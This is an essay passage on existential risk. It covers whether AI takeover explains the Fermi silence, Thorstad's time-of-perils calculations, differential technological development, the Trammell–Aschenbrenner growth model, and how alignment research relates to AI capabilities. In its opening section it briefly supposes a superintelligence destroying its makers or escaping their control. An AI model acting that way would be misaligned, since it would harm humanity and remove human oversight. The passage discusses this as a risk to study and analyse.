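Another objection is that an AI that destroyed its makers would still exist, and it could use matter and energy from other stars for almost any goal. It would therefore expand, probably more effectively than its makers could have, and we should see the results. Katja Grace raised this objection in *Light cone eating AI explosions are not filters* (2010), as did Hanson in the same year and Gregory Lewis in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the great filter* (2015).

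Garrett grants that machine civilisations would be especially well suited to space and could spread through the galaxy. Since we see none, he suggests that both the biological civilisation and its machine successor perish. This is plausible if AI sets off a nuclear war that destroys everyone's industry, but less plausible if a superintelligence has already defeated its makers. The filter would have to stop nearly all the machines as well as nearly all their makers. If a million such machines existed and only one in a thousand expanded, we would still have to explain why we see none of the 1,000 expansions.

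Perhaps the machines have no motive to expand, or do so quietly. Sergey Popov has proposed that rational AI would lose interest in large-scale expansion if the motive was mostly prestige or romance. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) replies that expansion is also a sensible way to preserve knowledge and insure against disaster. He calculates that accelerating a 10-kilogram probe to 1 per cent of the speed of light takes about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, which a one-gigawatt power station produces in about half a day.

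Ivliev therefore thinks that any old civilisation with autonomous industry in space would have sent probes through its region, and that the absence of probes here is evidence that no such civilisation arose near us. But he also expects the probes to be hard to notice. Nobody has searched the solar system thoroughly for 10-kilogram objects, so we hardly know whether any are here. So quiet expansion is a problem for the third premise of the filter argument as well as for the objection about AI.

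Very fast expansion would also be hard to observe. If machines a billion light years away set out towards us at 99 per cent of the speed of light, they would arrive only about 10 million years after the first light from their departure. We would see no sign of them until that light reached us, and observers like us might no longer exist once the machines arrived. The objection is stronger against slower expansions, which would be visible for much longer.

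The objection implies that AI takeover is not a good explanation of the silence, so the silence does not support the claim that AI will destroy us. But the objection does not imply that AI is safe for us. If intelligent life is rare, every civilisation that builds a superintelligence might lose control of it and we would still see an empty sky.

### The time of perils

In Carl Sagan's more hopeful sequence, civilisations gain the power to destroy themselves, and some then learn to control it and survive this "time of perils". The time of perils hypothesis is that existential risk will be high for a few centuries and then fall to a low level if humanity survives. Many people who think reducing existential risk is enormously important also think the risk is high now. Thorstad (2023) argues in *High risk, low reward* that these two beliefs are hard to reconcile without something like the time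 of perils hypothesis.

His simplest model gives every century the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. A century counts only if humanity survives it, so the expected value of the future is:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20 per cent per century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1 per cent, it is worth 999.

Suppose that someone now cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Survivors get this century, worth v, and then the future after it, worth v(1 − r)/r. Together these come to v/r, so the gain is:

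fr × v/r = fv

The risk r cancels out. Halving a 20 per cent risk raises humanity's chance of surviving this century by 10 percentage points, but the future it saves is worth only 5v. Halving a 2 per cent risk raises that chance by one point, and the future is worth 50v. Both reductions are worth 0.5v, the value of half a century. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth no more than the value of one century.

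Thorstad then changes the assumptions. If the nth century is worth n times as much as the first, the gain becomes fv/r, which is 5fv at a 20 per cent risk. If an action instead cuts the risk by 10 per cent in every future century, the gain at the same risk is only five ninths of a century's value. Neither change makes reducing the risk astronomically valuable, because high risk keeps the future short in both cases.

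A large and lasting fall in risk does. Let r be 20 per cent for two centuries and 0.1 per cent in every century after that. Once the safe period begins, the future is worth 999v. People who survive this century get v now and have an 80 per cent chance of getting through the next one, which brings another v and the safe future:

v + 0.8 × (v + 999v) = 801v

Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by 0.2f, so the gain is 0.2f × 801v, or about 160fv. A 10 per cent cut is worth 16 centuries. One sentence in the paper gives the figure as 160 centuries, but Thorstad's formula and table give 16.

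The following table gives the gain, in multiples of fv, for other lengths of the dangerous period and other levels of risk afterwards. The risk during the dangerous period is 20 per cent per century in every case.

| Dangerous period | 1% per century afterwards | 0.1% afterwards | 0.01% afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 16 | 160 | 1,600 |
| 5 centuries | 8.8 | 83 | 820 |
| 10 centuries | 3.6 | 28 | 269 |
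| 20 centuries | 1.3 | 3.9 | 30 |
| 50 centuries | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A long dangerous period removes nearly all the extra value, because humanity probably won't live to see the safe one.

The time of perils also fits poorly with a late filter. If a million civilisations each faced a 20 per cent risk per century for two centuries, 640,000 would reach safety, and the silence would need another explanation. For only one to reach safety, the dangerous period would have to last about 62 centuries. With a period that long, reducing this century's risk would again be worth only about fv for any of the later risks in the table.

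### Why danger before protection isn't enough

The gain of 160fv from cutting this century's risk depends on the risk staying low after protection arrives. Suppose that humanity goes through the same two dangerous centuries and then develops protection that keeps the risk at 0.1 per cent for a thousand years. After that, new technologies push it back up to 20 per cent permanently. The danger still comes before the protection, but the gain falls to about 2.6fv.

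Closing one vulnerability window therefore doesn't establish the time of perils hypothesis. A vaccine might end the danger from one engineered virus but do nothing about the next virus or nuclear war. The hypothesis requires total risk to stay low, including the risk from inventions nobody has thought of yet. Thorstad notes that people who think risk is high now usually blame powerful new technology. Future technology will probably be more powerful, so by the same reasoning the risk might rise.

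One reason to expect a lasting fall in risk is that humanity may become wiser. Sagan thought that our power had grown faster than our wisdom, and Toby Ord hopes that humanity will acquire virtues such as prudence, patience and unity. Thorstad finds these hopes too vague to justify expecting a large enough fall. For example, if a government that represents 5 per cent of the world's people cared about everyone alive, it would have at most twenty times as much reason to reduce existential risk, an increase he considers helpful but far too small. This dismissal seems slightly hasty, since a modest change in motives can sometimes produce a treaty that removes most of a particular danger. Removing nearly all danger for thousands of centuries would still require much more.

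Leopold Aschenbrenner gives an economic argument. As people get richer, additional consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they should move workers and research into safety. In his model, with C for the output of consumption goods, H for the output of safety and δ, ε and β as constants, the risk at any time is:

δ × C^ε / H^β

If consumption and safety outputs both double, the risk changes by a factor of 2^(ε − β). It falls if β is larger than ε. Otherwise, it can fall only if safety grows faster than consumption. Aschenbrenner proves that under a range of conditions, the best allocation of resources first lets risk rise, then drives it towards zero quickly enough for humanity to have a real chance of surviving for billions of years.

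Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for the hypothesis but has two main doubts. First, engineered pandemics and rogue AI come from advances in technology more than from consumption, and safety technology can be dangerous too, as with methods of deflecting asteroids. Second, societies may not choose the best allocation, because each country would like the others to pay for safety and politicians have to win the next election. The model therefore supports the claim that a rich society should make itself safe more strongly than the claim that it will.

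The last hope Thorstad examines is settling other planets. It would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risk at about one in 10,000 this century, compared with one in six for existential risk as a whole. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would be safe from a superintelligence that controlled the Earth. If he is right, settling Mars before superintelligence arrived wouldn't save us from it, which also counts against Garrett's proposal. Settlements light years apart would have more warning of trouble, but we probably won't have them for many millennia. In the table, most of the benefit is already gone if the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries.

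AI might also end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. Thorstad mentions this in a footnote but sets it aside as too large a topic for his paper. This omission leaves a considerable gap in his case, because such an authority is one of the few proposals that could reduce many risks at once and keep them low. But Bostrom counts a permanent global totalitarian regime as an existential catastrophe, so an authority that prevented extinction for ever could itself be the catastrophe if it destroyed most of what made survival valuable.

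Failing to prove a lasting fall in risk also doesn't show that it won't happen. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give a very high or very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years. The reply also cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who suggests that the usual figure of 0.1 per cent a year for extinction risk is at least ten times too high.

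Ng's point doesn't affect the basic result, since the gain is fv whatever the constant level of risk. It matters for actions that remove a fixed amount of risk, such as a programme that lowers the chance of extinction this century by 0.1 percentage points. On the constant-risk model, this reduction is worth 0.005v if the total risk is 20 per cent per century and 0.1v if it is 1 per cent.

Beckstead's point is more damaging to Thorstad's conclusion. If someone gives only a 10 per cent probability to the two-century time of perils and 90 per cent to a constant risk, the expected gain is still about 17fv. Moving 1 percentage point from the constant-risk case to a future in which the risk falls to one in a million per century after the two dangerous centuries adds about 1,600fv. The result then depends almost entirely on the probability of an extremely safe future, which nobody has a good way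 of estimating.

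## Changing the order to reduce existential risk

If a weapon is likely to arrive before the defence against it, people can try to reverse the order or shorten the gap. Bostrom named this strategy differential technological development in 2002. Its value depends on whether people can tell in advance which technologies will protect us, and whether they can change how fast those technologies arrive.

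### Bostrom's two versions

Bostrom's 2002 version is to slow the implementation of dangerous technologies and speed up that of beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He preferred this to relying on bans because he thought nobody could fully enforce a ban on a technology that was profitable and needed no rare materials or large factories. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, since a few violators do little harm, but a single violation could be fatal if it released robots that replicate themselves in the wild.

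For nanotechnology, which would build machines atom by atom, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers had the means to attack. For biotechnology, he wanted to promote research into vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological weapons as much as possible.

When Bostrom restated the principle in 2019, he extended it to technologies that could devastate civilisation without ending it. He also changed the 2002 term "implementation" to "development". A government that develops a vaccine but leaves it in a freezer has followed the 2019 wording while protecting hardly anyone. The 2002 wording is closer to what closes a vulnerability window, which is protection that people can use.

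Both versions are compatible with the Technological Completion Conjecture, because it doesn't fix the time between the arrival of a weapon and that of the shield against it. If a weapon is due in 2050 and a shield in 2070, with a 2 per cent annual risk of devastation in between, the chance of devastation before the shield arrives is about 33 per cent. If a government delays the weapon by five years and brings the shield forward by ten, both technologies still arrive in the same order, but the gap shrinks to five years and the chance of devastation falls to about 10 per cent.

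Bostrom has other reasons to think delay can help. Civilisation may be getting better at handling dangerous inventions, in which case the riskiest ones should come late. And even people who think devastation is unavoidable might prefer it to happen after they and their families are dead.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which the forum post *Differential technological development* quotes at length, Bostrom discusses scientists who say that cutting research on a dangerous technology is futile because somebody else will develop it. He remarks that people almost never use this argument against increasing funding, although it would apply equally well. National self-interest may explain this. If a technology gives its inventors a small benefit and does everyone a larger harm, each country may decide that the harm will happen anyway, so it might as well take the benefit. But if every country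 reasons this way, the harm happens only because they all expected it.

Some orders can't be reversed. If developers need samples of an engineered virus to test a vaccine, the virus has to come first, and policy can only shorten the time between the two. Bostrom also accepts that changing the order can't solve a problem where protection remains much harder than destruction however far technology advances.

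### Whether "protection first" is a platitude

Hardly anyone would object to the principle that protective technologies should come before dangerous ones. But if "protective" only means "whatever reduces risk by coming early", the principle is just that people who want less risk should do whatever reduces it. It rules out an action only if someone can distinguish protective technologies from dangerous ones before they exist and change how fast one kind is developed relative to the other.

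Bostrom recognises the need for classification. He says differential development doesn't really make sense in his original urn of inventions, where the colour of each ball comes as a complete surprise. He therefore suggests giving the balls textures correlated with their colours, so that inventors have some clue to a ball's colour before they draw it. He also imagines elastic bands between some balls, so that pulling out one drags others along.

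The clues might be too weak to be useful. Suppose ten out of 100 research projects would lead to something dangerous, and reviewers recognise 80 per cent of those but also raise a false alarm about 20 per cent of the rest. They would flag 26 projects, only eight of them dangerous. Slowing down all 26 may be worthwhile if the eight could kill millions of people, but perhaps not if the other 18 include vaccine research.

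People have often misjudged new technologies. When someone asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, he answered that it would make war impossible. Sandberg tells this story and another about Pyotr Ufimtsev, who worked in the Soviet Union in the 1960s, studying surfaces that don't reflect radar. Officials told him that his work had no significant military value, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to help design a stealth bomber.

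Chlorofluorocarbons would probably have passed any safety review in 1930. They replaced ammonia and other poisonous gases that could leak from refrigerators, and scientists realised only in the 1970s that the chemicals could destroy the ozone layer.

Sandberg nevertheless thinks foresight is sometimes possible. The danger may follow from a defining feature of the technology, as when researchers deliberately make a pathogen more transmissible. The technology may improve in small steps, so people can extrapolate from earlier versions. Or it may spread slowly enough for people to observe its effects before everyone has it, as happened with cars. Many technologies meet at least one of these conditions, but a cheap weapon that somebody discovers by accident might meet none of them.

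### Attempts to speed up protection

Sandberg suggests that the earliest attempt at differential development may have been in China during the Warring States period, which ended in 221 BCE. The followers of the philosopher Mo Zi tried to dissuade rulers from attacking their neighbours. They also developed and spread techniques for defending cities, and helped cities under attack, hoping to make aggressive war impractical.

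In one story, the engineer Gongshu Ban has built ladders for the state of Chu to use against the city walls of Song. Mo Zi uses his belt to represent a wall and defeats nine simulated attacks. He then reveals that 300 of his followers are already on the walls of Song with his defensive machines, and the king of Chu gives up the invasion. The story may be a legend, but it illustrates why deployment matters. The ladders came before the machines that Mo Zi sent to Song, but Song was still safe because the machines were on its walls before the attack. But wars between the Chinese states continued for centuries, and Sandberg admits that teaching siege defence is unlikely to abolish war.

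Governments have greatly sped up some technologies in modern times. Sandberg thinks the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each brought its goal forward by a decade or more. But both were part of a contest between great powers and took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget, and few protective technologies will ever get that much funding.

Solar power is a more encouraging example. The price of a solar panel has fallen by about 20 per cent each time the total number ever shipped has doubled. At that rate, a tenfold fall in price requires a little over ten doublings, which multiplies the total shipped by nearly 1,300. Governments that paid for expensive early panels therefore helped cheap ones arrive sooner.

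Sandberg also argues that speeding up good technologies is easier to organise than stopping bad ones, because one willing party is enough. If 20 laboratories each have an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to release a dangerous organism, the chance that at least one does so is 64 per cent. If 20 funders each have the same independent chance of supporting a valuable safety project, the chance that at least one does so is also 64 per cent. The comparison is somewhat too favourable to protection, because one grant can't vaccinate the world against a pandemic started by one laboratory.

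Markets sometimes speed up protection without any deliberate policy. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives the example of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner. Three Comets crashed in the first year, the aircraft never really recovered commercially, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer jets. He calls this feedback a safety loop. It works well when customers bear an obvious and immediate risk, but poorly when the harm falls on other people, takes decades or is hard to measure, as with most existential risks. We therefore shouldn't expect consumer demand to put protection first.

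### Attempts to slow down danger

Nielsen considers Bostrom too dismissive of imperfect bans. He says the locks on his house are worth having even though they wouldn't stop a determined burglar. Opposition to nuclear power didn't stop it altogether, but plausibly stopped or delayed some types of nuclear technology by making them too expensive to develop. This may or may not have been good for humanity.

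A government can also slow down a technology by controlling something every developer needs. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing circuits on computer chips. From 2018, the United States pressed for restrictions on ASML's sales to China, and Nielsen thinks competitors might need well over a decade to copy the machines. Few dangerous technologies depend on one supplier as heavily as advanced chips do.

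Governments sometimes act before a weapon is in use. A 1995 United Nations protocol banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. The Red Cross said this was the first time since the ban on exploding bullets in 1868 that states had outlawed a weapon of military interest before anyone used it in battle. Sandberg reports that interest in such weapons seems low, but that armies have developed lasers that dazzle people or blind sensors, which may partly circumvent the ban.

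### Three ways for one technology to make another safer

A more detailed version of Bostrom's principle comes from researchers associated with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, in *differential technology development preprint on the concept*, announced a paper on when and how the strategy can work. Sandberg, who is one of them, gives their principle in his chapter: "Leverage risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing." He describes three types of technology that can do this:

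- A safety technology modifies the risky technology itself. Carbon capture reduces the emissions of a coal-fired power station, and electronic locks make it harder to fire a nuclear weapon without permission.
- A defensive technology leaves the risky technology as it is and reduces the harm. A vaccine does this for a virus.
- A substitute provides the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does for coal.

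Each type has a different best time to arrive. A safety technology should be ready while engineers are still designing the risky one, because safety features added later often work badly. The United States began fitting locks to its nuclear weapons in the 1960s, but resentful officers delayed the work for years and may have deliberately set some codes to a row of zeros. A substitute should arrive before the risky technology has customers, factories and lobbyists. A defensive technology can arrive later than either, as long as people have it before someone causes the harm.

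This version is more informative than Bostrom's because it concerns pairs of technologies. A vaccine, for example, may protect against a particular virus without being protective in general. Sandberg adds that, to succeed, the protective technology should act directly on the problem, spread easily, and build on something that already works. Research policy must also be able to affect its development, since funding can't produce every invention.

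These conditions lead to specific recommendations. If researchers are going to modify influenza viruses to study how they become more dangerous, Sandberg wants funders to support developing vaccines against all influenza viruses, or building deliberate weak points into the modified ones. Both proposals are substantive because someone could dispute them.

### Nielsen's hard cases

Even with pairs of technologies, it can be hard to decide which one is protective. Nielsen gives five examples.

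| Technology | How it might reduce risk | How it might increase risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear forces that can survive an attack | They deter other countries from attacking first | They can devastate a country, and their owner might use them first |
| A shield against missiles | It stops incoming missiles | Its owner has less to fear from starting a war |
| Vaccines | They protect people from disease | An attacker could immunise its own people and then release the disease |
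| Brain-computer interfaces | They might help people keep up with superintelligent machines | Companies or governments might use them to influence people's thoughts |
| Geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate | It might limit global warming | It might disrupt the Indian monsoon and the harvests that depend on it |

Nielsen has heard some well-informed people call brain-computer interfaces obviously defensive and others call them obviously offensive. Opinions also change with what people fear most at the time. In 2002, when the public worried more about nanotechnology, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies most worth promoting for safety, and Nielsen suspects that few people would do so now. Bostrom also listed surveillance, which Nielsen expects to increase risk by default.

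Nielsen therefore doubts whether differential technological development is well enough defined to be a useful category. He grants that it is often clear whether an existing technology reduces risk, as with flame-retardant building materials. But the concept is supposed to help people judge new technologies over the long run, where he thinks the answer is often very complicated. This is a practical problem because funders already support this kind of work, and a bad classification could lead them to create more danger than they remove.

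The cases are clearer if we classify a particular use of a technology rather than the whole technology. Take a shield that can stop 50 missiles. If an enemy launches 1,000, the shield makes little difference, since 950 still get through. But if the shield's owner strikes first and destroys all but 50 of the enemy's missiles, the shield can stop the rest. A shield that could stop 1,000 missiles would also protect its owner from a full-strength attack, though the owner might still feel freer to start a war.

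The same approach works for geoengineering. Bostrom warned only against forms that would let random individuals drastically alter the climate by themselves, though Nielsen takes him to regard geoengineering as obviously offensive. Bostrom's warning would not cover a method that needed a large fleet of aircraft and the consent of many governments. For brain-computer interfaces, Nielsen himself says much depends on who owns them, how secure they are and whether they have a single point of failure. People can speed up the safer designs without first deciding whether the whole technology is good.

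This reply leaves some of the difficulty. Whether a shield makes war less likely may depend on who governs the country that owns it in 30 years, and classifying it correctly today would require predicting that. The principle then adds little, because the prediction supplies nearly all the information. Nielsen recommends that independent evaluators with different backgrounds reassess such work regularly. Sandberg is more optimistic, because he thinks people disagree less about what would make a technology safer than about whether it is good.

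Nielsen also raises an objection that better definitions can't answer. Differential development assumes that more technology will solve the problems technology causes, so it tends to move power towards people who understand and control technology. Someone who lives near a dangerous laboratory might prefer closing it to waiting for a better vaccine.

### Superintelligence or nanotechnology first

Bostrom's best-known application of the principle is to recommend developing superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology. He argued in 2002 that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence sooner or later. If it came early, it could advise on policy and greatly speed up nanotechnology, which would shorten the time during which dangerous self-replicating robots existed without adequate defences. Having nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer.

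*Superintelligence* makes the comparison more explicit. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both it and, later, superintelligence. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it can handle the risks of nanotechnology, so humanity faces only one of the two risks. So there could be a case for hastening superintelligence even if it is the most dangerous technology. Bostrom adds that this assumes superintelligence is equally risky whenever it arrives. If people would use extra time to make it safer, delay might be better.

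Suppose that superintelligence carries a 30 per cent risk of existential catastrophe if it comes first, and otherwise removes all risk from nanotechnology. The chance of survival is then 70 per cent. If nanotechnology comes first, it carries a 20 per cent risk, and superintelligence follows with some risk b. The chance of surviving both is 0.8 × (1 − b), so nanotechnology first is safer only if:

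0.8 × (1 − b) > 0.7

This requires b to be below 12.5 per cent. The delay has to remove more than half of the original 30 per cent risk. More generally, if a is the risk from superintelligence when it comes first and n is the risk from nanotechnology when it comes first, the condition is:

b < (a − n) / (1 − n)

With a at 30 per cent, the limit depends heavily on the danger of nanotechnology.

| Risk if nanotechnology comes first | Later risk from superintelligence must be below |
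|---|---|
| 5% | 26.3% |
| 10% | 22.2% |
| 20% | 12.5% |
| 25% | 6.7% |
| 30% | no risk is low enough |

The calculation makes several assumptions:

- Superintelligence removes all the risk from nanotechnology if it goes well. If it left a 10 per cent risk, the limit of 12.5 per cent would rise to about 21 per cent.
- Superintelligence arrives eventually in either case. If a world with nanotechnology could decide never to build it, b would be zero.
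- Nothing else threatens humanity during the delay. If other dangers added a 5 per cent risk, the limit would fall to about 8 per cent.
- Nanotechnology doesn't make superintelligence more dangerous. It might do so by providing much faster computers before anyone had learned to control the machines that ran on them.

Nanotechnology might also make superintelligence safer. Bostrom mentions one important exception to his argument. People might want to reach superintelligence by uploading (copying human brains into computers), and nanotechnology would make that much easier.

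The calculation also treats the two risks as fixed, although both probably depend on the length of the delay. A longer delay gives people more time to make superintelligence safe, but also more time for somebody to release a destructive robot. In one hypothetical case, nanotechnology has arrived and carries a 1 per cent risk a year until superintelligence comes, and the 30 per cent risk from superintelligence halves with every 20 years of delay.

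| Delay before superintelligence (years) | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% |
| 10 | 71.3% |
| 20 | 69.6% |
| 40 | 62.0% |

A ten-year delay is slightly better than none, while a 20-year delay is slightly worse. The order is the same in every row with a delay, so a claim about which technology should come first can't settle whether a delay is better than none unless it also specifies the gap.

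Nielsen objects to Bostrom's premise that superintelligence would shorten the vulnerable period. If superintelligence helps attackers more than defenders, it could lengthen that period. Suppose dangerous robots are 20 years away and defences against them are 30 years away. A superintelligence that speeds up both kinds of research fivefold reduces the gap from ten years to two. But if it speeds up research on the robots tenfold and on the defences only twofold, the robots arrive in two years and the defences in 15, which increases the gap to 13 years.

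A defender of Bostrom could reply that a superintelligence might stop people from building the robots, in which case it wouldn't matter whose research it had helped more. That is possible if a single well-behaved system has enough authority over everyone else, but much less likely if each of several rival governments has its own superintelligence. Sandberg also warns that even a superintelligence may be unable to handle some risks. He points out that humans are superintelligent by the standards of most animals and still invent things they can't manage.

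Nielsen himself doesn't conclude that superintelligence should come last. He finds it at least plausible that people will need it to develop protective technologies, a prospect he calls unsettling.

### Speeding up everything equally

Differential development requires someone to choose between technologies. A simpler policy would be to speed up or slow down all of them without trying to change their order. In the simplest model of competing rates, raising every rate by the same factor doesn't change which capability is likely to come first, but it shortens the wait between them.

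*Differential technological development* quotes Christiano's argument that a general speed-up has little effect in the long run. In his example, replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900 would have made the nineteenth century much more pleasant, but afterwards the same things would have happened 100 years sooner. Tomasik (2015) is more pessimistic in *Differential intellectual progress as a positive-sum project*. He thinks advancing technology may generally do more harm than good, because society needs to become more peaceful and enlightened before it has extremely powerful tools.

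Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, reach almost the opposite conclusion. In their simplest model, the risk of catastrophe in any year depends only on the current level of technology. Faster progress means that humanity spends less time at each level, including the dangerous ones. If A is the level of technology and δ(A) is the annual risk at that level, the accumulated risk is:

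X = ∫ δ(A) / (rate of progress at A) dA

The probability of survival is e^(−X), so doubling the rate of progress at every level halves X.

For example, suppose a civilisation has to pass through three levels of technology before it is safe. It spends 50 years at the first level, 100 at the second and 50 at the third, with annual risks of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1 per cent. The accumulated risk is 0.05 + 0.5 + 0.05, or 0.6, and the chance of survival is about 55 per cent. If the civilisation advances twice as fast, the accumulated risk falls to 0.3 and the chance of survival rises to about 74 per cent.

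People living through this might easily think the faster path was worse. After 50 years, the faster civilisation has spent 25 years at the most dangerous level and has a 14 per cent chance of having destroyed itself, compared with 5 per cent for the slower one. The advantage of speed appears later, when the faster civilisation has reached safety and the slower one is still in danger.

If no level of technology is ever safe enough, catastrophe is certain eventually, and a temporary speed-up can't make it more likely. Stopping progress doesn't help in this model either, because a civilisation that stays for ever at a level with some risk will eventually suffer a catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that a return to the technology of 1924 would largely force humanity to repeat the nuclear standoffs of the last century.

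However, the timing of a catastrophe matters as well as its total probability. A civilisation that stops at an annual risk of 0.01 per cent lasts 10,000 years on average, while one that moves on to a permanent annual risk of 1 per cent lasts about a century. Both are certain to end, but most people would prefer the first. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration can shorten a civilisation's life expectancy when long-term survival is impossible.

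#### Why richer societies might be safer

The simple model doesn't explain why risk should ever fall, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a government that can give up some consumption to reduce risk. Thorstad criticised an earlier version of this idea, Aschenbrenner's argument that people will spend a larger share on safety as they get richer.

The annual risk in the new model is:

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

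Here x is the share of possible consumption that people keep, and δ̄, α and β are constants. Better technology raises the risk, while giving up consumption lowers it. Because β is larger than α, people can become safer without getting poorer by spending all the gains from new technology on safety. As in the earlier version, risk under the best policy first rises and then falls. Humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if the value of extra consumption declines quickly enough as people get richer.

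Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate this from 1949 onwards. They choose the constants so that the risk is about 0.1 per cent a year now and starts to fall about 25 years from now. The chance of long-term survival is then about 65 per cent, and a sudden ten-year jump in all technology would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points. These numbers illustrate the model and aren't a forecast, since the chosen constants determine when the risk starts to fall.

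There is some evidence that demand for safety grows with wealth. Nielsen notes that companies introduced leaded petrol, asbestos and DDT with relatively little oversight, whereas new products today often face demanding regulators. He suggests that the slowdown in economic growth since about 1970 may partly result from this caution. But regulators usually respond to harms that people have already seen, and they could not do so after an existential catastrophe.

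#### Risk per year and risk per step

These results all concern what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call state risk, which depends on how long humanity stays at a given level of technology. Nuclear stockpiles create state risk because every additional year is another chance of war. Transition risk comes from developing something new. The first atomic test would have been an example if it could have ignited the atmosphere. Bostrom makes the same distinction in *Superintelligence*, where he remarks that running through a minefield twice as fast doesn't halve the danger.

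How acceleration affects transition risk depends on how the danger changes with speed. Suppose a series of inventions has an accumulated risk of 0.5 and people make all of them in half the time.

| Effect of doubled speed on annual risk | New accumulated risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 78% |
| Doubles | 0.5 | 61% |
| Quadruples | 1.0 | 37% |

In the middle row, each invention has a fixed chance of causing a catastrophe, so speed makes no difference. The economist Charles Jones uses this assumption in a model he compares to Russian roulette. The last row might describe laboratories that race each other and skip safety checks. If all the risk came from new inventions, stopping altogether would be safest, because humanity would never take the remaining steps.

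Good policy can make acceleration safer if one precaution covers many experiments. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example is testing wastewater for new pathogens, which reduces the risk from every biological laboratory in the area. By contrast, every laboratory has to buy its own protective equipment.

#### When the speed-up is uneven

The result for state risk also requires everything that affects risk to speed up equally. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which technology makes the world more dangerous while separate safety measures improve at a fixed pace, so that the annual risk at time t is:

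δ = A / (1 + t)²

If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, the accumulated risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 per cent. If technology speeds up so that A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, but the safety measures don't speed up, the accumulated risk is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

This example probably explains much of the disagreement with Tomasik. A speed-up that looks uniform to scientists may be very uneven for society as a whole, because a government can double its research budget but can't make treaties, elections and changes in public opinion happen twice as fast. If a weapon is 20 years away and the institutions needed to control it will take 30 years to build, there is a dangerous gap of ten years. If laboratories start working twice as fast, the weapon arrives in ten years and the gap grows to 20.

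Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that governments choose the best policy, at least eventually, though they cite work finding current policy far from optimal. They conclude that slowing technology down reduces total risk only if government failures are severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of speed. But they say that differential development, such as supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens, may well do more good than speeding up or slowing down all research.

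### Safety research and more capable AI

AI alignment, the attempt to give AI systems goals that don't conflict with human flourishing, is now a common example of differential development. Sandberg says the approach is very clear here, since disaster seems likely if powerful AI arrives before a way to make it safe. He thinks people want AI too much for a ban to be plausible, so he recommends developing safety methods faster.

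Speeding up safety relative to capabilities is difficult if the same research advances both, a link Bostrom illustrates with balls joined by elastic bands. Nielsen and others have argued that some alignment work has plausibly brought superintelligence closer. Suppose that powerful AI is eight years away and a good safety method is ten years away. A project that brings the safety method forward by two years and powerful AI by three widens the gap from two years to three, even though it succeeded as safety research. If the project instead brings the safety method forward by three years and powerful AI by one, it closes the gap.

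A pause in training more capable AI systems, which the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023, would change the order by delaying a risky technology rather than by speeding up protective ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner mention such calls as an example of slowing development for the sake of survival. But their result is about uniform acceleration, and a pause only in AI would let work on vaccines and other protective technologies continue, so the result doesn't show that such a pause would increase risk.

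Whether a pause would help depends partly on whether safety researchers need newer models to study. With the same dates as before, a two-year pause would close the gap if safety research continued at full speed. If researchers could work only half as fast without newer models, the safety method would arrive after 11 years and powerful AI after 10. AI companies often argue that they have to build better systems to learn how to align them. Nielsen agrees for the usual form of the problem, but thinks building them is also likely to be destabilising, because it leads to many more capable systems that nobody has aligned.

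He calls this the stability problem. A method that makes one company's system safe doesn't stop an enemy or a careless rival from building an unsafe one. Within a few years, tiny teams can often outperform today's leading systems, so the number of people who could build an unsafe system grows quickly. The protection arrives in time only if everyone able to build such a system is using the safety method, or someone can stop those who aren't.
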